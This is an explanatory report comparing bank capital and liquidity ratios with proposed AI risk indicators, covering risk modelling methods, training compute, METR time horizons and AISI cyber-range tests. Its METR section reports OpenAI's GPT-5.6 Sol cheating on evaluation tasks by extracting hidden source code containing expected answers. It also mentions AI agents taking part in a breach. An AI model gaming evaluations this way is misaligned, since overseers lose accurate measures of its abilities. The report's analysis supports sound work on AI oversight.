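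One study compared about 100 large international banks, looking at those that failed or needed rescue in the financial crisis and those that survived. The leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, distinguished the two groups, but the risk-weighted ratio did not. The FDIC (2013) cites a similar result from OECD economists, who studied 94 banks over 2004–2011 and found that the leverage ratio was a highly significant indicator of default, while the risk-based ratio was not significant.

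Risk-weighted ratios have sometimes been better predictors than simple ones. Estrella, Park and Peristiani (2000) found that simple ratios predicted American bank failures between 1989 and 1993 as well as risk-weighted ratios up to two years ahead, but less well over longer periods. Mariathasan and Merrouche found that the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor in 2007–10 under certain conditions. De Gregorio (2012), in *Comments on the Dog and the Frisbee*, was persuaded by Haldane and Madouros but thought that simple rules were better at predicting crises in "most environments", which allows for these exceptions.

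The leverage ratio may also have identified weak banks well partly because many banks had no reason to manage it. Before the crisis, the international rules had no leverage requirement, and European banks arranged their balance sheets around risk-weighted requirements. A minimum leverage ratio gives banks a reason to prefer risky assets, since it requires as much equity for a Treasury bill as for an unsecured loan to a start-up. The ratio's past success is therefore not a reliable guide to how it would work as the main rule.

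Ellis, Giannetti and Jotikasthira, in *The Stringency and Complexity of Post Crisis Bank Regulation*, find some support for this worry. They had a language model compare pairs of regulatory changes from 21 economies and judge which constrained banks more and which created more compliance work. They then tracked SRISK, a market-based estimate of how much new equity a country's listed financial firms would need if share prices fell by 40% in six months. In the two years after rules became both stricter and more complex, SRISK was on average about a third lower than they estimate it would otherwise have been. After changes that were strict but simple, the reduction was smaller, faded within about a year and was not statistically significant.

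They argue that this is because banks can get round a simple rule more easily. They cite research by Cetorelli and Kundu (2026) on American banking groups that faced the Basel III rules in 2015. The groups moved equity from lightly regulated subsidiaries into their banks. This raised the banks' capital ratios by 5 to 8 percentage points, but each group's total equity did not change.

The evidence for complex rules is weak. The ranges of uncertainty for the two kinds of rule overlap, and the paper's abstract gives a smaller fall in SRISK, equivalent to about 22%. SRISK also leaves out unlisted lenders, where some of the risk may have gone. Ellis and colleagues call their estimates suggestive, which seems right. Their result is still compatible with that of Haldane and Madouros, because a simple measure may be the best way to sort firms that are not trying to improve their scores, while several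 overlapping rules are harder to evade. AI developers would start trying to improve their scores on an indicator as soon as their freedom to release models depended on it.

### Silicon Valley Bank

At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company reported a risk-weighted capital ratio of about 12% and an unweighted leverage ratio of about 8%, both well above the minimum. Neither ratio had signalled danger before regulators closed the bank on 10 March 2023.

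The bank served technology start-ups and had quadrupled in size within a few years. It put much of its customers' deposits into long-dated government and government-backed bonds, which had low risk weights because they carried little risk of default. But when interest rates rise, old bonds that pay less than new ones lose market value. The bank's bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point would cut their value by roughly 6.2%. Under American rules, all but the largest banks could leave such losses out of their capital until they sold the bonds. The bank reported equity of $15 billion, but with its bonds valued at market prices, its equity was minus $3 billion.

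If the example bank's 20 of government bonds had the same duration and interest rates rose by three points, the bonds would lose about 3.7 in value. Equity would fall from 5.2 to 1.5 and the capital ratio from 10% to 2.8%, but the example bank would still report 10% under the rules that applied to Silicon Valley Bank.

The bank was also exempt from the liquidity coverage ratio until December 2022, when its short-term borrowing passed a regulatory threshold. The Federal Reserve's review estimated that the bank held about 9% less in easily sold assets than the full rule would have required that month, and 17% less in February. The bank's own 30-day stress test had shown too little liquidity in July 2022, but supervisors seem to have accepted its argument that the shortfall was "operational" rather than real.

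On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and was trying to raise equity. Uninsured customers, who held 94% of its deposits compared with about 45% across the industry, had good reason to withdraw their money first. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the day after. Together, these sums were about four-fifths of its deposits at the end of 2022. The liquidity coverage ratio is based on the assumption that ordinary companies will withdraw at most 40% of their deposits in 30 days, so even a bank that met the full rule exactly would probably have run out of cash on the second day.

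Barr (2025) notes in *Risks and Challenges for Bank Regulation and Supervision* that the previous record failure had unfolded over several weeks. He adds that venture capital firms and wealthy individuals, whom the rules treated as ordinary depositors, behaved more like professional financial traders. To correct mistakes that the crash exposed, he wants large banks to count unrealised losses on bonds available for sale, and regulators to revise their assumptions about withdrawals.

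### Supervisors who had the numbers

Tarullo, who sat on the Federal Reserve's board from 2009 to 2017, sees Silicon Valley Bank as a textbook case of a bank that complied with the rules without having the resilience they were meant to ensure. In his view, regulators have already decided, through capital and liquidity requirements, how much risk of failure to accept in return for more lending. He thinks that supervisors' main purpose, now that detailed rules cover so much of banking, is to find the banks that meet those requirements while taking more risk than regulators intended.

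Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors concentrated on its process for managing liquidity and paid too little attention to its actual position. When the bank's models of liquidity and interest rate risk gave bad results, the bank changed the models' assumptions. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning, but supervisors failed to respond quickly or firmly.

He doubts that better officials would be enough, partly because few voters or politicians want less lending while the economy is doing well. In 2006 the American agencies proposed guidance for banks with high concentrations of commercial property loans, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many after large losses on such loans. An AI supervisor could expect similar pressure over a popular product that had not yet harmed anyone.

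Tarullo is cautious about drawing conclusions from three bank failures. Inspectors general report on banks that collapse, not on those that examiners saved, and hindsight makes reasonable decisions look foolish. He reads the broader research as evidence that supervision makes banks safer overall. But three of the 30 largest American banks failed within two months, and he takes this as a sign that supervision may not be effective enough at banks that already comply with the rules.

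### Credit Suisse

Silicon Valley Bank's failure can be blamed partly on loopholes, but Credit Suisse, one of the world's most important banks, faced the stricter international standards. At the end of 2022 it reported a capital ratio of 14.1%. Its liquidity coverage ratio averaged 144% over the last quarter, even though customers withdrew about 138 billion Swiss francs of deposits that quarter. On 15 March 2023 the Swiss central bank and the financial regulator, FINMA, said that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later the government announced that UBS would take it over.

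Years of scandals and trading losses had destroyed customers' confidence, which none of the four ratios measures. Still, the liquidity coverage ratio had averaged 192% in the third quarter, and anyone who followed its fall from there would have seen trouble, even though both figures easily met the requirement. But the run itself caused the fall, and officials could learn little from it that customers did not already know.

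Officials had also made one of the figures look better than it was. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2024 that FINMA had granted Credit Suisse's parent company a concession in 2017 on how it valued its subsidiaries. Without it, the parent would have fallen short of its capital requirement by 2022. The parent's ratio was exact and comparable, but it reflected a decision by officials that most outsiders could not easily assess.

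### What depends on a record of losses

Ratios were useful even at banks where they were falsely reassuring, and some of those benefits do not require a long record of losses.

| Benefit | Evidence from banking | Does it need frequent, recorded losses? |
|---|---|---|
| Money that absorbs losses | UBS paid 3 billion francs for Credit Suisse, whose books showed about 45 billion of equity, and depositors lost nothing | No, but deciding how much is enough does |
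| A calculation that others can repeat and correct | Revaluing Silicon Valley Bank's bonds turned $15 billion of equity into minus $3 billion | No, but it needs published inputs and an accepted way to value them |
| A ranking from safer to riskier | 32 banks ordered the same borrowers in much the same way | Partly, since the methods grew out of past defaults |
| Correction of bad estimates | Back-testing exposes a poor VaR model within a year or so | Yes |
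| A minimum that triggers action | Both banks were above theirs shortly before they failed | Yes, to show that the minimum is in the right place |

Supporters of AI metrics can reasonably conclude that an imperfect metric would still be useful. Bank ratios began as rough guidelines and five crude risk weights, and 25 years later large banks still assessed identical loans differently, yet hardly anyone proposes to abolish the ratios. An AI indicator that outsiders could recalculate, and that prompted officials to ask questions, would do part of what the early capital ratios did. Developers could also publish enough detail for critics to work out a different score, as analysts could with Silicon Valley Bank, which disclosed the market value of its bonds in its accounts.

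The same history supports a more pessimistic conclusion. Government bonds are among the easiest assets to value, and their prices are public and change every day, yet supervisors failed to act on a loss the bank itself had disclosed. AI supervisors would be less likely to catch a dangerous ability that the developer had not measured, and there would be no equity to absorb the consequences.

The optimistic reading is stronger when supervisors treat a number as a reason to investigate, because a poor indicator then mostly wastes an examiner's time, but the pessimistic reading is stronger when they treat it as a reason to stop. Silicon Valley Bank's 12% capital ratio was calculated correctly under the rules, and the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that supervisors had taken comfort from the high credit quality of the bonds that were ruining the bank.

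## Estimating AI risk as a probability of loss

If AI supervisors could express danger the way banks express the risk of a loan, they might write, for example, that releasing a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of harm above $1 billion. Banks base their estimates on thousands of past defaults. Nuclear engineers estimated the probability of meltdowns without a comparable record, so researchers who want a similar figure for AI usually start with the engineers' method.

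### How nuclear engineers estimate rare accidents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first large attempt to estimate core damage frequency, the yearly rate of accidents that severely damage a reactor's fuel. No large American plant had ever had a meltdown, so the commission's engineers could not estimate the rate by counting meltdowns. They broke the accident into smaller failures and gave each a probability, an approach called probabilistic risk assessment, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues recount in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

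The approach uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from something going wrong and branches at each safety system, which either works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. In an invented example, a plant loses its outside power supply 0.05 times a year and needs one of two diesel generators, each of which fails to start 2% of the time. If both fail, the plant runs on batteries, and in 10% of cases the staff don't restore power before the batteries run out:

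*0.05 × (0.02 × 0.02) × 0.10 = 0.000002 a year, or once in 500,000 years*

Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 is correct only if the generators fail independently. If a shared fault such as contaminated fuel stops both of them one time in 1,000, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0004 to 0.0014, and the accident becomes three and a half times as likely. Engineers repeat the calculation for every initiating event and add up the results to get the core damage frequency, which the commission aims to keep below 1 in 10,000 a year.

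Nobody can check that total directly, because at 1 in 10,000 the 94 or so American reactors would have about one such accident a century. But engineers can check the inputs. Plants test their generators regularly and record every failure. A reactor also has a finite list of parts, and its pipes and pumps don't change their behaviour to defeat the safety systems. Jackson and colleagues doubt that the method transfers easily to AI, because it assumes analysts can specify the possible failures in advance. General-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings, make decisions in ways that are hard to follow, and can produce errors that look like correct answers.

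Even for reactors, the first estimate of total risk was disputed. The 1975 study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Independent reviewers concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the commission said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The accident began with a small leak that the operators misread. The study had identified small leaks and human error as greater dangers than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on.

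### From an attack to an annual loss

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines risk modelling as building detailed scenarios and then estimating the likelihood and severity of each step. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn that definition into a procedure. Most of them work at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, and they developed the procedure for cyberattacks, where criminals already use AI and analysts can count losses in dollars. It has six steps:

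1. Choose the scenarios. Analysts combine a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The categories used for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so analysts drop the implausible ones and favour attacks that have happened before.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. An attempt usually succeeds only if every one of a series of steps does, and each step has its own probability.
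3. Estimate the baseline, which is the value of each factor when attackers get no real help from AI. Analysts use police and industry data and past cases, and an outside expert reviews the figures.
4. Choose an indicator of what an AI model can do. So far the indicators have been benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that analysts can rank by difficulty.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The change is called uplift.
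6. Combine the answers into a range of annual losses.

To check whether experts scrutinised the baseline, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three.

The fifth step turns a test score into a probability. An expert might estimate how likely a crime group is to develop a certain piece of malware if a given coding task is the hardest that its AI model can solve more than nine times out of ten. The expert answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Each answer includes the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. The panel then discusses the answers, with experienced forecasters questioning the reasoning, and each expert revises their own answers alone.

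Suppose the revised answers average 5%, 6%, 8%, 11% and 15% for the five tasks. A new model that can solve the third task but not the fourth would get an estimate of 8%. A supervisor could get an estimate for every new model as soon as somebody had run the benchmark on it, without convening another panel. The accuracy of these estimates would depend on the experts' curve and on whether the benchmark measures skills that attackers need.

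The sixth step uses Monte Carlo simulation, which means repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to get an annual loss. Thousands of repetitions produce a distribution of losses. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues use a distribution with this mean:

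*mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6*

If an expert thinks an attack most likely costs $20 million but could cost anything from $5 million to $65 million, the mean is $25 million. The expected loss can therefore be higher than the product of the experts' best guesses.

### A worked example

The table shows invented best guesses for one type of ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

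| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $20 million | $20 million | 1 |
| Expected annual loss | $40 million | $144 million | 3.6 |

Small increases in the success rate of each step of an attack can substantially increase its overall chance of success. If an attack has six steps that each succeed 60% of the time, about 5% of attempts succeed. If each step succeeds 66% of the time, about 8% do.

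The uncertainty in the factors also multiplies. If each of the three uplift factors could lie anywhere from 1 to 2, the total could lie anywhere from 1 to 8, for an annual loss of $40 million to $320 million. A simulation narrows this range only by assuming how the factors are related. If all values from 1 to 2 are equally likely and the factors are independent, 90% of the draws fall between about 1.8 and 5.5. If the factors rise and fall together, because a model that helps with one part of an attack tends to help with the others, 90% fall between about 1.2 and 7.4. The chance that losses more than quintuple rises from 10% to 29%, even though the experts' range for each factor is unchanged.

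Supervisors also need to know the chance of a very large loss, which an expected loss can hide. Without AI, the criminals in the example succeed twice a year on average. If one success in 1,000 costs $1 billion, the chance of a billion-dollar attack is about 0.2% a year. With AI, they succeed 7.2 times a year on average. Suppose the model also helps them reach larger targets, so that one success in 200 costs $1 billion. The chance of a billion-dollar attack is then about 3.5% a year, about 18 times the baseline, but the larger targets raise the expected loss only from $144 million to $173 million.

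Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their ranges reflect the experts' uncertainty about average values, so the method probably underestimates risk where a few extreme events cause much of the harm. They advise modelling those events separately.

### What nine cyber models found

The companion study *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateurs who alter invoices to intelligence services that steal state secrets. It based the steps of each attack on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. Its indicators were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. It estimated risk at two levels of ability: the best AI models of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of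 BountyBench, and a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both sets.

The October 2025 models raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. The hypothetical model raised it much further. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor in any of them.

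These results depend heavily on who made the estimates. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and then revise them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts.

Murray and colleagues could compare the human experts' estimates with the AI's only on the small-company scenario. The AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. Because the factors are multiplied together, the human experts' figure for the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the AI's. Murray and colleagues conclude that the AI may have systematically underestimated total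 risk.

In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the AI estimated that attackers with the October 2025 models would do less harm than attackers without AI. It wrote that the tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. The researchers also attribute the result to the ranges the AI supplied, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those of the baseline. In the earlier formula, narrowing the range for damage from $5–65 million to $15–25 million cuts the mean from $25 million to $20 million, even if the best guess stays at $20 million. Part of the apparent reduction in harm may therefore come from how the AI described its uncertainty.

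The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet and recommend them only for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first. They assume that attackers have full access to the models and that defenders do not adapt. The first assumption makes the estimates less useful for judging a developer, whose main contribution to safety may be preventing criminals from using a model's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues propose adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards.

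The method's most promising feature is that its predictions can be proved wrong. One of the ransomware models implies that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, attacks per criminal group will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice. If that rise did not appear, the researchers would have to revise the estimates, much as a bank has to explain repeated breaches of its Value at Risk. The test would be less clean than the bank's, because defences and AI models would keep changing while security companies counted the attacks.

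### Networks and bands

Jackson and other colleagues had earlier proposed a method aimed more directly at regulators' thresholds. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box is an uncertain event and each arrow shows that one event affects the probability of another. Murray and colleagues also use such networks in their calculations, but they model one type of attack at a time. Jackson's network covers the conditions, including the state of defences, that together determine whether the danger from AI-enabled cyberattacks crosses a threshold.

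Suppose analysts think there is a 30% chance that a new model can write working attack code for hospital systems. They put the chance of a billion-dollar attack within a year at 8% if it can and 1% if it can't, so the overall chance is 3.1%. They then run a test that capable models pass 90% of the time and incapable ones 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability rises to 66% and the chance of the attack rises to 5.6%. If it fails, those chances fall to 5% and 1.4%. If regulators limited the chance of such an attack to 5%, the test result would determine whether the developer had to act, and an examiner could trace that decision back to each assumption.

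The network becomes harder to fill in as it grows. An event that depends on five yes-or-no conditions needs 32 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, avoid precise figures. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and areas of impact, and trace how each could lead to harm. They then place each harm in one of ten levels, which combine its severity with a broad band of likelihood. To find the likelihood they multiply three estimates:

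*P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)*

If the estimates are 90%, 10% and 2%, their product is 0.18%, which falls in a band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Doubling the last two gives 0.72%, which is still in that band, so moderate errors often make no difference. When the result is near a boundary, however, even a small error can move it into a different band.

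| Method | Result | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios (Murray and colleagues) | A range of expected annual losses | Finding the steps where AI helps attackers most | Covers only the chosen scenarios |
| Bayesian network (Jackson and others) | The probability of crossing a set threshold | Updating an estimate when a test result arrives | Needs many probabilities and cannot show feedback |
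| Bands (Wisakanto and colleagues) | A level from one to ten | A broad survey of possible harms | Hides differences within a band |

### Why the estimates are hard to trust

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Murray and Wisakanto co-wrote the paper, so many of its criticisms come from people who build these models.

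One obstacle is that analysts can measure uplift only against a world without AI, and that world is disappearing as criminals adopt the technology in ways that victims don't notice. The usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't record whether AI played a part, and sources disagree widely about the damage from the same kind of attack. Eventually, the only way to measure uplift may be to compare volunteers' performance with and without AI. Murray and colleagues accept that a baseline without AI doesn't apply in the same way to a model that escapes its developers' control.

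Most current risk models also treat their inputs as independent, which is seldom justified because AI abilities tend to improve together. The workshop paper points out that a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Nobody has the data to estimate each relationship. Murray and colleagues add that evaluators may fail to bring out everything an AI model can do. This error would lower the estimates in every scenario at once, and they expect its probability to matter more than any other input.

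Nobody has validated the expert estimates against catastrophes, because there have been none. Some of the nine experts in the ransomware study seem to have struggled without a record of outcomes. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline they had just read, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI models as estimators may be circular, since a model with a systematic bias about its own abilities could introduce that bias into the risk figures.

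Finally, modellers have not agreed on how to structure a risk model. If one developer used a fault tree and another a Bayesian network for the same attack, a supervisor could not easily tell whether the results differed because of the AI models or because of the risk-modelling methods. By contrast, banks that give identical loans different risk weights still use the same formula.

The workshop proposes building several models of each danger and comparing them. Two models might put annual losses at $50 million and $500 million and still agree that better staff training would reduce them more than a new firewall. This agreement would help a supervisor set priorities, but applying a threshold requires the dollar figures. The paper also notes that a risk model covering only some scenarios gives a lower bound on the total risk, while a threshold should be compared with a cautious upper estimate.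 So if the estimates for the listed scenarios are sound, a total above the limit is enough to justify holding an AI model back, but a total below it does not show that the AI model is safe.

### Events that nobody has listed

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises the deeper objection that insurers need to know roughly what events could occur before they can model losses. They treat a year's losses as a random number of events, each with a random size. The economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. The paper considers AI a harder case because nobody has thought of some of the relevant events, a condition that John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty.

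They compare AI with medicine. A regulator assessing a new drug may not know how often it will harm the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and what it costs. Medicine took over a century to develop the shared definitions and reporting systems used to count such harms. AI has nothing similar, and analysts who estimate its dangers from past events will miss new ones.

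The scenario method is open to this criticism because it deliberately favours attacks with a history, on the grounds that new kinds of attack will probably make up a small share of the risk over the next 12 months. Seven months after the study was published, OpenAI's agents took part in the breach of Hugging Face. The attacker was a group of AI agents, which fits none of the study's attacker types, from hobbyists to state intelligence services. The breach shows how quickly such a list can become incomplete, though one case does not show that new kinds of attack cause much of the total damage.

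Probability models usually account for missing causes with a leak term, which is the chance that the harm happens through a path outside the model. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. This may matter little for common attacks, but for a catastrophe the leak could be larger than the risk from all the modelled paths combined. If the modelled paths give a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year and the others 1 in 1,000, the true figure is 11 times the modelled one. No data exist to help choose a value for the leak.

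Carpenter and colleagues still propose estimating the risk. One team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would put a probability and a cost on each, in repeated rounds. The federal terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Their process would gradually identify events that nobody had imagined. It could also calm exaggerated fears, since a vague disaster often looks less likely once somebody has to write down each step. But it cannot show how many unimagined events remain.

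The usual reply to radical uncertainty is that building a risk model is useful even if nobody trusts its overall estimate. Jackson and colleagues argue that the work exposes hidden assumptions, gaps in the evidence and steps where an attack is likely to fail. The ransomware study supports this argument because its experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the size of the damage than about the chance that each step succeeds, so officials now know which data to collect first. The *Reactor Safety Study* identified the importance of small leaks while its overall estimate was in dispute. This is a strong argument for requiring developers to build risk models, but it does not justify treating a low risk estimate as permission to release an AI system.

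### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, while a capability threshold limits what a model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, give the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a set amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds better founded, because harm is what people want to prevent and a dangerous capability is only one of its causes. But risk is much harder to estimate reliably than capability. They therefore recommend that developers define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

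Suppose a rule lets an AI model add at most $100 million to expected annual losses from ransomware. If the best estimate for a model is $104 million but the plausible range runs from zero to $280 million, its developer could defend a figure below the limit and its critics could defend one above it. The estimate is more useful for setting a threshold in advance. Officials could ask experts at what level of ability the extra loss would probably reach $100 million, find the benchmark task that corresponds to that level, and require stronger safeguards for any model that solves it. Evaluators could then check whether a model had crossed the threshold without estimating its risk again. If new evidence changed the estimate, officials could change the threshold.

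Koessler and colleagues also argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that risk thresholds should influence decisions more directly if estimates become reliable. Standard risk management expects an organisation to set its criteria for acceptable risk before it starts its analysis. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that emerging frontier safety practices are often inconsistent with these established frameworks.

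Since 2024, researchers have published working models of AI risk, where previously there were mostly proposals, and the law has begun to call for such models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the largest developers to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, although Jackson and colleagues note that it does not define these methods and that experts disagree about what they are. The models' reliability has improved less, and the researchers who produced the most detailed estimates still advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe by its size, with figures close to those in the FRONTIER Act, and requires developers to assess the risk of causing one. Unlike the FAA's guidance for airliners, it does not set a limit on how likely such an event may be before a developer has to stop.

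## Evaluation results as a substitute

If officials cannot yet limit risk directly, they have to limit what a model can do or tends to do, and evaluations are the main way to measure either. An evaluation result would be a reasonable substitute for a bank ratio if it met four conditions. A worse score should indicate more danger. The same score should mean the same thing for different developers. An outsider should be able to repeat the test and get roughly the same result. The score should keep its meaning once developers have a reason to improve it. Bank ratios don't meet these conditions perfectly either, so an AI indicator only has to meet them well enough to be useful.

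### Training compute

The crudest indicator ignores what the model does and counts the computation that went into training it:

*training operations = chips × operations per chip per second × share of capacity in use × seconds of training*

Suppose a developer runs 25,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the developer uses 40% of that capacity. The total is about 8.6×10²⁵ operations, above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the FRONTIER Act's 10²⁶. Two auditors with the same purchase and electricity records should get similar totals, and the unit is the same for every developer.

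Training compute is only weakly linked to danger. Koessler and colleagues call it a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and recommend it only as a first filter, which is useful because a developer can forecast it before training begins. Better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations. A model's ability also depends on how much computation it may use when somebody runs it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured this effect in *More compute, more capability* by varying the number of tokens a model could use on each task. With 2.5 million tokens, the leading models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a human expert about two hours. With 50 million tokens and the same training compute, they had an 80% chance on tasks that take an expert about 14 hours.

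A developer could train a model just below a legal threshold and let it work longer on each task. Training compute can help a supervisor decide which companies to examine, but it is a poor guide to whether a company has become more dangerous since the last examination.

### METR's time horizon

METR, the evaluation group with staff inside Anthropic, expresses ability in hours. It gives a model more than 100 software tasks and records how often the model completes each one. It also estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results:

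*ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b × (log₂ H − log₂ t)*

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, and *b* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *H* is four hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 88% chance on a one-hour task and a 27% chance on an eight-hour task. The horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, not how long they take the model, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

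Hours are easier to interpret than a percentage on an unfamiliar test, and METR has used the same unit since 2025. But the time horizon also depends on how METR counts runs in which a model cheats, and this choice changed the result greatly when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In some runs the model exploited faults in the test environment instead of solving the task, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

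| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

A rule restricting models with a horizon above 24 hours would have allowed GPT-5.6 Sol under the standard method and restricted it under the other two. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are needed to estimate a strong model's horizon, even though excluding them seems the fairest choice.

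A supervisor could require everyone to use the standard method. Results would then be easier to compare, but a model that cheated more would score lower and so appear less capable. METR instead relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of its rivals. That conclusion is sensible, but it depends on an examiner's judgement, and some of the evidence came from the company being examined.

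Cheating added to uncertainty that already existed. METR had earlier estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

### A simulated break-in

AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's model became the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

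Ten runs of each version are too few to establish that the success rate doubled from 30% to 60%. After 3 successes in 10, the 95% interval, which is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 65%, the model would succeed three or fewer times in about one in 40 sets of ten runs. After 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%, so any true rate between 26% and 65% is compatible with both results. If both versions had a true rate of 45%, their scores would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons.

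AISI had other reasons to think the newer version was stronger. It solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. Counting completed steps also uses more of the information in each run. The first version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. But an official who saw only "30%" and "60%" could read too much into the difference. A tester would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of telling those two rates apart. Small samples are one of the cheapest faults of evaluations to fix. On AISI's newest range, the median successful run of OpenAI's strongest model cost $168, so 42 runs would cost roughly $7,000.

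Comparing companies is much easier when a public agency tests every model itself. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's pass rates on expert-level hacking tasks for four models from two developers: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The top two are clearly ahead of the others, but their order means little because AISI had published 73% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks a few weeks before.

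It is less clear how closely these results track danger. AISI's first ranges had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

### Whether people do better with AI

Uplift trials come closer to measuring danger because they test people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The volunteers attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was the share who completed the core sequence of tasks, which was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet-only group.

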